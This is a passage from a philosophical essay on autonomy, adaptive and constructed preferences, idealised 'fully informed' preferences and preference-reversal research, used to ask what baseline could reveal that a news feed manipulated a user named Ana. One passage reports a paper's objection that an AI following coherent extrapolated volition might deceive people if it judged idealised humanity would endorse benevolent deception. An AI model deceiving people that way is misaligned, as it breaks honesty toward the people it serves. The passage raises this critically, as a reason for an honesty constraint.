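One way to distinguish Walden Two from an ordinary childhood is to ask whether people can later assess their values critically. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* holds that people who can do this need not be the ultimate source of their values, although it adds that upbringing also shapes the standards they use. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* gives two explanations for why brainwashed people seem unfree. If they are unfree because they lack ultimate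 control, a happy childhood is no better than brainwashing, since nobody has ultimate control over her childhood. The other explanation, which fits the encyclopedia's view, is that brainwashing damages their psychological capacities, and if that is right, most parents don't make their children unfree. A girl whose parents raise her in a religion and also let her argue about it can keep her faith or lose it, and either result is reasonably called hers.

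The philosopher Mikhail Valdman goes further and says that origins are irrelevant. He thinks a desire becomes a person's own when she deliberates and decides that it is worth keeping and acting on. *Autonomy and History: How a Desire Becomes One's Own*, a reply to Valdman, argues that both his view and accounts that require proper origins demand too much. Ana, for example, has probably never deliberated about whether to keep liking bicycles.

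### Contents and circumstances

None of these accounts restricts what a person may autonomously want. Gerald Dworkin, who defends this neutrality, accepts that someone could autonomously want to live as a slave. Substantive accounts deny this, or at least require that the person be able to tell good values from bad ones. Susan Wolf holds that a responsible agent must be able to form and revise her values by recognising "the True and the Good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). In Wolf's example, which Talbert retells, JoJo is a vicious dictator's son who has grown up unable to see that his own cruelty is wrong. JoJo may feel no inner conflict. More facts might not help him see the wrong, so Wolf's condition differs from asking what he would want if fully informed.

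Relational accounts tie a person's autonomy to their social position. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) distinguishes a causal version from a constitutive one. The causal version holds that people need certain relationships to develop and exercise autonomy, which hardly anyone disputes. The constitutive version holds that a person's autonomy consists partly in their social standing. Marina Oshana, who holds a view of this kind, describes a woman who has given up medicine for a life of complete dependence under the Taliban and who sincerely endorses that life. Oshana denies that the woman is autonomous, because other people now control how she lives.

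Christman replies that, for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who would autonomously choose to have her preferences formed that way, as a person entering a strict religious order might. If we tell her that her choice isn't her own, we are assessing how well she governs herself rather than describing how she does it. Defenders of substantive accounts can answer that a theory that counts a contented slave as self-governing leaves out the reason people value self-government.

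A standard of good values is poorly suited to detecting manipulation, whichever view of autonomy is right. JoJo's values would fail the standard even if he had arrived at them on his own, and he would meet it if a chatbot manipulated him into being kind.

### The fox and the grapes

Preferences can also go wrong without a manipulator. An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting to restricted options. Jon Elster, who made the idea prominent in *Sour Grapes* (1983), takes his example from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we measure welfare by how far people get what they want, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he no longer wants them. Elster thought this a serious problem for utilitarianism.

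Elster contrasts the fox with people who practise character planning, which means deliberately shaping their desires to fit what is possible. Stoics and Buddhists recommend something like this. In both cases the person ends up wanting what she can have. But the fox's desires change without his knowing it, as a way of reducing frustration, and typically because he comes to think less of what he can't get. A character planner knows what she is doing and tends to look for more to like in what she has. Suppose Ana's local newspaper closed and she now says local news was always dull. She may have deliberately accepted the loss, or her desires may have changed without her knowing it, as the fox's did, and she would say the same thing either way. It would help to know what she said about local news when she could still buy the paper. Elster likewise thinks we can be surer that necessity didn't shape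 a want if the person was free to do otherwise.

Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to severe deprivation. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and lacked reliable clean water. Before a government awareness programme arrived, they seem not to have been angry about this or to have thought their lives could be different. Nussbaum concludes that we can't judge how people are doing by asking whether they are satisfied, and proposes using a list of central capabilities instead, such as bodily health and the use of one's mind.

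Critics worry about who applies such a standard to whom, because once an outsider has labelled a woman's preference adaptive, anything she says in its defence can look like further evidence that it is. Uma Narayan makes this complaint about how Western writers discuss women who veil. The women she describes, from a secluded Sufi community in Delhi, are bargaining within limits they understand quite well. They dislike some things about the veil, value others, and know the consequences they would face if they stopped wearing it.

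In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under bad conditions, and if we have reason to think the person would give it up under better ones. She doesn't treat such a preference as proof that the person lacks autonomy. A woman who eats last and least may believe that she deserves less, or she may be keeping the peace with a husband she depends on. Khader wants development workers to treat their suspicion as a reason to talk with her and find out which. If the woman listens and doesn't change her mind, this seems only to delay the disagreement, but it does prevent outsiders from settling the matter without her.

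### Whose values does an observer find?

Outsiders' own moral values may also bias their judgement of which preferences are really someone else's. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies on how people think about the "true self", the person someone supposedly is deep down. In the first, observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second repeated this result and found that observers' own moral values influenced what they took another person's true self to be.

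One case in this research involves a man who is attracted to other men and believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief to it. On Frankfurt's account, the answer should depend on whether the man himself sides with the desire or the belief.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), Lee and Feldman repeated the first two studies. Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted their study plan before they collected any data. Participants again saw changes for the better as more reflective of the true self than changes for the worse, but the effect was smaller. FORRT's replication database entry, *Value Judgments and the True Self*, gives the effect sizes for a question on which participants had to pick one answer. Partial eta squared, roughly the share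 of variation in answers associated with whether the change was good or bad, was 0.39 in the original (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.51) and 0.20 in the replication (0.16 to 0.23). These figures measure the general tendency to see the true self as good, not how much observers' political differences matter.

Lawrence Hirschfeld, Radu Umbres and Victoria Fomina each questioned whether the findings hold outside the West. Strohminger replies to them in *'True self' Journal Club*.

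The tendency may also affect judgements that sound more neutral. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue that people's moral views influence whether they say that someone values something or is weak-willed, and that beliefs about the true self explain both effects. This is a problem for applying Watson's account to other people, because doing so requires judging what they value.

Ana's friend finds politics tedious, so he is likely to think the real Ana is the one who read about cycling. Another friend, who believes citizens ought to follow politics, might say Ana came into her own that year. If a researcher asks people like these to label which of Ana's preferences are authentic, and then trains a model on the labels, the model will partly learn what the labellers approve of. The researcher could check for this by swapping the subjects in the history, so that the feed turns a reader of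 politics into a cycling enthusiast. If the labellers change their verdict on whether the new preference is authentic, they were probably judging the subject rather than how Ana came to like it.

### What a model would have to know

To apply a structural account to Ana, a model needs information about her present attitudes, including her attitudes to her own desires, but nothing about last year. Her clicks show which desires moved her, but not whether she wanted to be moved by them. Her remarks on a weekend without the phone are more useful, and on Watson's account it matters that she was calm when she made them.

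Historical accounts require a record of what the feed showed her, what she did in response and what else was going on in her life. Christman's version also requires a prediction of how she would have reacted if she had understood what was happening at the time, and no log contains that. For Mele's conditions, the model would need data on what she valued before the change and whether she still values any of it. To identify an adaptive preference, it would need a record of the options she had when the preference formed.

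A constitutive relational account adds facts about Ana's circumstances, such as whether anyone controls her money or could punish her for what she reads. A substantive account also requires a standard for which values are worth having. Even a complete record of Ana's life and opinions would not provide that standard, so someone would have to supply it, and Ana might reasonably ask who chose it.

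## Can the baseline be what a person would want if fully informed?

One way to avoid choosing Ana's values for her is to correct only her facts and her reasoning. The result is an idealised preference, meaning what a person would want if she were fully informed and reasoned well. Philosophers developed the idea mainly to explain what is good for someone. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would make her unhappy, so it seems better to ask what she would want if she knew.

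### What each correction does

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by going over the relevant facts repeatedly, vividly and at the right moment, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. He counted desires as irrational if they would fade under it and the rest as rational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, gives the example of a twenty-year-old who wants to start smoking. She knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying of lung cancer, but that is too far away to worry her. Since she already has the relevant information, the therapy would work, if it does, by making her feel the force of what she knows.

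The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. If Ana knew all the relevant facts, she would know about the housing plan. If she reasoned carefully, she might notice that the last forty articles she read about a scandal added little to the first three. In a calmer state of mind, she might not open the next furious post.

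In Peter Railton's version, the fully informed self acts as an adviser. A fully informed Ana would have no use for a news app, because she would already know the news, so we should ask what she would want the actual Ana to want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) states the view as follows: something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Shemmer argues that my informed self can't reasonably want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, so its advice depends on what it could reliably explain to me.

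Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies the correction to everyone at once. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. His running example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky makes four changes:

- If people knew more, false beliefs would no longer mislead them, and Fred would ask for box B.
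- If they thought faster, they would find better means. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought.
- If they were more the people they wished they were, they would lose desires they disown. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants.
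- If they had grown up farther together, they would have influenced one another. Yudkowsky doesn't want to predict who Fred would become alone in a padded cell.

The AI then acts where people's corrected wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Others doubt there is that much agreement to find. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that any morality that could please everyone would have to be thin, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing has a single coherent end point.

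Telling Fred about the box gives him a fact, but the later changes turn him into someone else. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the corrected wish to the person's present self. He thinks people helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because they are bad at predicting corrected wishes and too fond of running other people's lives. By that rule, Ana's friend can tell her about the housing plan, but if she hears him out and isn't interested, he can't insist that she really wants to read about it.

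### Living every life in turn

To be fully informed about how to live, a person would need to know what each possible life is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the full-information approach unworkable. Reading about life in a monastery doesn't tell you what it is like to live there, so the informed self would need to experience each life from the inside. If she lives them one after another, each life affects how she experiences the next. After ten years in Tokyo, she can't find out what village life is like for someone who has never left the village. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it isn't clear that anyone could take in so many lives at once and judge them sensibly. Sobel also worries that the informed self, used to perfect knowledge, might think her ordinary self would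 be better off dead.

Connie Rosati (1995) similarly argues that what people can appreciate depends on their traits. A shy person who imagines a party will imagine it as a shy person. To appreciate every life from the inside, someone would need traits that no single person can combine. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati also questions the adviser's authority, arguing that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Ana might not care what a strange, all-knowing version of herself would want. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of her motivation. If we include those ideals when we construct the informed self, its advice will reflect something Ana cares about.

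In a comment on the online article *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the adviser must take on the outlook of everyone she might become. He would think heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason for giving it to him. He would rather have accurate predictions of each life judged by his current values. He admits he doesn't know how an adviser that isn't conscious could judge which experiences are worth having.

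### Two facts in two orders

Most of these problems matter less for Ana's feed, because she can decide what to read over breakfast without having lived as a nun. But she still has to learn the facts in some form and in some order.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that there are many ways to represent the same facts, and they affect people's desires differently. A photograph of an evicted family and a table of rents can both be accurate. Brandt wants the facts to be vivid, which favours the photograph, but different photographs can also affect desires differently. We can't choose the one that moves Ana by the right amount, because we were supposed to learn that amount from the procedure.

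The order matters too. Suppose that Ana is going to learn two facts:

- **Fact A:** the vote on the housing plan will decide her rent.
- **Fact B:** the council has ignored its last three public consultations.

If she learns A first, she worries about her rent and starts following the plan. She then learns B and decides that someone should watch the council. She ends up wanting two political articles in ten, both about the plan.

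If she learns B first, she decides that following local politics is a waste of time. When she then learns A, the rent seems like one more thing she can't influence, so she ends up wanting articles about cycling and none about politics.

In both cases, she knows the same facts and hasn't made any obvious mistake. Her current six political articles in ten are four too many by the first result and six too many by the second. Ten facts would have 3,628,800 possible orders.

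David Enoch, quoted in the online discussion *Against Utilitarianism*, points out that typical defenders of idealisation think the informed response determines what is good, rather than tracking an independent truth about it. On their view, we couldn't settle the question by testing which order leads people to the truth more often.

Brandt could reply that Ana should go over both facts until their order stops mattering. That may work if first impressions wear off, but they can also harden, since she may interpret each repetition in light of what she already thinks. Another reply is to keep only the preferences she would form whatever the order. Both versions of Ana want fewer than six political articles, so the baseline could include that and leave the exact number open. Yudkowsky takes a similar approach on a larger scale. When the prediction could come out several ways, which he calls "spread",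 he wants the AI to keep options open.

We could also correct only for the facts that bear on the choice, rather than assume full information. Vallier, in *Moderate Idealization*, notes that this model is not meant to give a determinate answer, and discusses the worry that it collapses into the radical version. The worry is reasonable, because whatever justifies telling Ana one relevant fact seems to justify telling her the next.

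### Is there a rational agent inside?

Behavioural economists often correct people's choices for mistakes in order to work out what they really prefer. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists explain the mistakes psychologically but take the inner agent's rationality for granted.

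In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and chose whether to sell it back for the same sums. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. The difference is hard to justify, but we can't tell from that which figure is mistaken, or whether the students had a true value for the mug at all.

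Infante and colleagues argue that even a perfect reasoner might not have a fixed preference. In their example, Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is just like Joe but has unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health, but he can't calculate how to weigh enjoyment against health. If his reasons leave the choice open, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent, as Joe does. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

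People do sometimes correct their own preferences, as the statistician Leonard Savage did in a well-known example. In one imaginary choice, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. When he redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, he saw that only eleven tickets made any difference to either choice, and that they offered the same prizes both times. He decided that he preferred the safer option in both cases and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he could also have restored consistency by taking the risk in both, since his theory ruled out the combination without determining which preference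 to change.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, answers that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. He bases the correction on structural rationality, which he distinguishes from procedural rationality and which roughly concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. If Ana prefers cycling to politics, politics to food, and food to cycling, her preferences don't fit together, and we can say so without supposing that a more rational Ana is hidden inside her. This answers the psychological objection, but, as in Savage's case, there may be several ways to make her preferences fit.

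Infante and colleagues accept correcting a choice when the right answer is uncontroversial, as when someone picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same electricity. They also discuss a more practical defence by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, who consider a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about such choices. The doctor can use those answers to estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, then remove both effects from the model. Bleichrodt and colleagues admit that the existence of true preferences is controversial, but consider this the best available method when someone has to decide. Infante and colleagues don't object if the doctor claims only to be tidying the data, which they call regularisation. That may be enough for the doctor, but a tidied model of Ana is weak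 evidence that the feed led her away from something she really wanted.

### Honest ignorance and helpful lies

Suppose we could solve these problems and knew that a fully informed Ana would want two political articles in ten. Without the feed, she would have wanted three. Her preference would have differed from the fully informed one only because she hadn't heard of the housing plan, even though no one had manipulated her. Almost everyone is ignorant of something that would change what they want, so a test that treats every departure from this baseline as manipulation would detect manipulation nearly everywhere.

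We could instead ask whether the feed took her further from the ideal. Without the feed, she would have been one article away from it, and with the feed she is four away. This avoids blaming the feed for ordinary ignorance, but it requires knowing what she would have wanted without the feed. We would then use the comparison with a year without the feed to detect that it changed her, and use the ideal only to judge whether the change was for the better.

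Influence that uses bad means can also pass the test. Suppose the app's developers think Ana ought to follow the housing plan, so the app shows her a false report that her rent is about to double. She is alarmed, loses interest in the national quarrels and now wants two political articles in ten, both about the plan. That is what she would want if fully informed, so the influence passes the test. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim for, raises a similar objection to coherent extrapolated volition. An AI that followed it would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would endorse some benevolent deception. The paper proposes making honesty a constraint that even people's idealised wishes can't override.

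A defender could reply that a fully informed Ana would also have preferences about how others influence her. If she would object to the false report, then the report goes against her idealised preferences even though her new reading habits don't. This is a sensible repair, but it works only if she would object. Some people are glad that a scare got them to see a doctor, even after they learn that someone exaggerated it. If Ana would be glad too, her idealised preferences give us no grounds for calling the false report manipulative, and we would have to judge it by what the app did.

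## Are preferences there before anyone asks?

The baselines discussed so far assume that there is a definite number of political articles Ana would prefer, such as three in ten without the feed or two in ten if she were fully informed. But many decision researchers think that people often have constructed preferences, which they form when a question or choice comes up instead of retrieving them from memory. If Ana's preference about political articles is like that, the feed may have given her a preference without replacing one she already had.

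### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should also ask more for it.

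In the first experiment, 173 male students did this with imaginary money, and the analysis covered six pairs. They chose the safer bet about half the time, but 73% of them then put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 83% never showed it. The students didn't seem to be indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preference for the safer bet about as strongly when they later reversed it (3.10 on a four-point scale) as when they didn't (3.06).

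Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, but not far enough. Starting from $16 therefore leads to a higher price than starting from $4. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, fits this explanation. The relative size of the possible wins was related only to the prices students gave, and the possible losses were related only to their choices.

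Preference reversals also occurred when people played for real money, which addresses the objection that students with nothing at stake don't try very hard. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money, after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. When they had chosen the safer bet, they still priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino. The 44 people who finished the game, including seven dealers, reversed in 81% of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet and 10% of those where they had chosen the riskier one. Most played with five-cent chips, although one lost $82.75 in a game.

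Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had three times chosen a near-certain win of 400 points over a 31% chance of 1,600. Yet each time he had asked for more points to give up the long shot (500, 650 and 550) than to give up the near-certain win (400). When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

Similar reversals occur when payments differ in delay rather than risk. In experiments reported in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people tended to choose the payment with the shorter delay but to put a higher value on the one with the longer delay.

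### An arbitrary number followed by orderly answers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could decide whether they really bought one of the products. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

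Over 95% of the same students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. The overall level of their answers depended on an irrelevant number, but the answers were orderly relative to each other. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

The effect also appeared with something people had just experienced, so uncertainty about the products can't fully explain it. In another experiment, 132 people, mostly students, listened to an unpleasant noise and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Some had first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents, and others one of 50 cents. The first group asked for 40 cents on average and the second for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds. The effect also persisted in auctions among 53 students,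 where bids within each group of bidders converged, but towards different levels depending on the number they had started with.

When people considered several numbers in turn, the first one mattered most. Half of 44 students considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents as payment for hearing three similarly unpleasant noises, and the other half considered the same amounts in the opposite order. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three amounts, but those who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who started at 10 asked for 45.

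Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If a shop charges $40, she doesn't buy it, and if it charges $3, she does. At $25 she might or might not, but once she has said yes, she treats that answer as a precedent. She will then say that a better bottle is worth more than $25, so she appears to have known her own values all along.

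These were small samples, mostly of students at one university. But if feeds work in a similar way, Ana's first weeks with the app could have influenced how many political articles she chose later. She now consistently prefers investigations to gossip, and gossip to opinion polls, but that would then be weak evidence that she ever wanted six political articles in ten.

### Defending a choice you didn't make

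People can also lose track of what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had people choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly gave them the other one as their choice. People failed to notice even conspicuous differences and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, which the researchers call choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed that the effect was real, which counts against the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to speak up.

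It also occurs with political opinions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed people during a close Swedish election on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They used sleight of hand to change people's answers to match the opposite camp, then asked the respondents to explain their views. People detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and some changed their voting intentions afterwards.

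Part of this result did not replicate in Argentina, where *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. This suggests that part of the original attitude remained, although they couldn't report it.

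It is less clear how long the changes last. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about their survey answers made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily". Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that some shifts in political attitudes can last. *Self-delivered misinformation* tested memory instead by later asking people what they had answered. When they had accepted an altered answer, they reported an answer shifted in the direction of the alteration 68% of the time. They also misreported 19% of their unaltered answers.

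Conversely, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted when they seemed to have reached it by the wrong action, and that this changed their later preferences.

People can fluently explain choices they didn't make, so Ana's explanation that there was an election is weak evidence that her preference came before the feed, even if the explanation is accurate.

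### Does asking change what people do?

Asking people about an action changes how often they do it later, which is called the question-behaviour effect. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of the effect and estimated it at 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would have gone for a health check anyway, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 60%.

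The effect is smaller in stricter studies. In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) included only randomised trials of health-related behaviour. Across 43 trials with over 100,000 people, they estimated the effect at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09), which would raise that half to between 52% and 53%. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies were more likely to be published if they found an effect. The estimate was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04) in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, compared with 0.09 in the other 37.

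Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but small, though their preregistered trials are also compatible with no effect. These trials measured behaviour, so people's preferences might have changed without affecting what they did. Still, the results give little reason to fear that a few questions about politics would noticeably change what Ana reads. Repeated questions may not have much effect either. *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior* found little systematic change in people's measured physical activity while researchers kept prompting them to report it. But the study had no comparison group, so it could have missed an increase in activity that began as soon as the study did and lasted throughout.

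### The same question ten times

People with settled preferences should give much the same answer when asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

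People departed from their usual answer around 10 to 18% of the time on the controversial questions, but gave the same answer about 99% of the time on questions where nearly everyone agreed. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study answered every repeated question the same way each time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the larger study, people took longer to give answers that differed from their usual one (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one question). They also changed their answers more often when the two patients were nearly equal according to the researchers' estimate of each person's priorities.

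Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from different sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average. That is only slightly more than the 73% agreement between models of two different people, each trained on all of that person's sessions. Part of the disagreement between sessions comes from having so few answers in each one, since models of a simulated person who always followed the same rules agreed only 89% of the time.

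### Preferences that hold firm

Much of this evidence comes from close choices, unfamiliar tasks or numbers that people rarely have to state, such as a price for hearing an unpleasant noise. In one of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, an irrelevant number changed that price without changing how bad students thought the noise was. Students with high social security numbers asked for more money than those with low numbers, but they didn't rank the noise as any more annoying relative to missing a bus or buying spoiled milk.

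Stronger preferences seem harder to change. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Rieznik and colleagues found that people's confidence and level of agreement distinguished political answers that were easy to manipulate from those that were very hard to change. However, the students who reversed their choices between bets had rated their preferences as fairly strong, so a strong preference isn't guaranteed to be stable.

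Kanwal and Tran also distinguish passing wants from abstract values such as security, achievement and benevolence, which are relatively persistent. These values guide choices without determining them. Ana may have valued being an informed citizen for twenty years, but that doesn't settle whether she wants two or five of every ten articles to be political.

### Three ways to read the evidence

People may have settled preferences that every method measures with some noise. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise alone can make people's choices point to different preferences than the prices they give. Suppose that 60 people slightly prefer a safe bet and 40 strongly prefer a risky one. When asked to choose, they all pick the bet they prefer. Pricing the bets is harder, and people with a slight preference often get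 it wrong. Only 33 of the 60 price the safe bet higher, while all 40 who prefer the risky bet price that one higher. The safe bet is therefore favored in 60% of the choices but only 33% of the price comparisons, although nobody's preference has changed.

O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalyzed 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two more recent papers. Looking only at totals across people, they found 80 to 90% of the experiments consistent with stable preferences. The more recent experiments also linked each person's choices to that person's prices, which allowed a sharper test. With further assumptions about the noise, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data, so either the preferences weren't stable or the assumptions were wrong. Choices were more cautious than prices in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half.

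People may instead have a vague preference, which the question makes precise. This is how Ariely and colleagues explain the wine results, and it explains why the first number matters most. It also fits the kidney decisions reasonably well, if people have only a rough idea of how many years of waiting should outweigh a year of life.

Another possibility is that people have no preference until someone asks, and then work one out in whatever way the question suggests. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* found that people were quite regular both when choosing and when pricing, but that the two tasks seemed to involve very different mental processes. Random noise around a single preference would not obviously produce that pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that people had no preference beforehand, since one of the tasks could be a biased way of measuring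 an existing preference.

What a baseline could be for Ana depends on which of these is true of her:

- **A settled preference, measured with noise.** The baseline is a single number with a margin of error. If we could ask the Ana who never had the feed on four separate days, she might say two, four, three and three articles in ten, which averages three. Six would then be a real change, but four might not be. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias that affected all four answers in the same way.
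- **A vague preference.** The baseline is a range, say from two to five. Six is still outside it. If she had ended up at five, we couldn't say that the feed had taken her beyond what she would have accepted, even if it was the reason she settled on five and not two. Asking her also uses up some of the evidence, because her first answer may narrow the range.
- **No preference until the question.** There is nothing to recover, so the baseline has to specify a procedure, such as what she would have said after an hour's calm thought with nobody suggesting a number. We would need a reason for choosing that procedure other than that it finds her true preference. Her friend could no longer say that the feed displaced what she wanted, but he could still object to how it got her to want something new.

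Ana can fit more than one of these descriptions. She has ridden a bicycle every week for years and would probably say she prefers cycling news to recipes however anyone asked her. Her preference on national politics may be only a range. She has never heard of the housing plan, so she probably has no preference about reading articles on it until someone tells her it exists.

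## Which changes of preference count as a person's own?

If someone tells Ana about the housing plan, she may start wanting to read about it. A baseline fixed at what she wanted a year ago would count both this interest and her new taste for quarrels as departures, so it would treat growth as damage. A baseline that follows her present preferences would never detect manipulation, because any preference the feed creates in her immediately becomes part of the baseline.

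To avoid both faults, we need to distinguish legitimate changes, which the baseline should follow, from illegitimate ones. Philosophers have mostly studied this distinction using changes more dramatic than Ana's.

### A promise to a younger self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

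Parfit contrasts this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds your judgement. But the middle-aged Russian is of sound mind, and most people think such a person can always release others from a promise they made to him. His wife can refuse him only if she believes that the man she promised is, in some sense, no longer there. Parfit finds this belief understandable. He thinks a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, which can weaken, and that after a great enough change we can speak of an earlier and a later self.

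Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning also undermines the young man's plan. If people can bind only their present selves, he had no right to give away land that a later self would inherit. His wife has also had some twenty years to change, so she may no longer be the self who promised. Her husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, traits and projects, so he presumably keeps some right to release her from the promise. Beck adds that if the change of self is like a death, she is now his widow, whereas the document requires the consent of his wife.

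Nobody manipulated Parfit's Russian nobleman, but if we took his youthful ideals as the baseline, we would see manipulation in a change that may have come only from twenty years of running an estate.

### Choosing what you can't yet imagine

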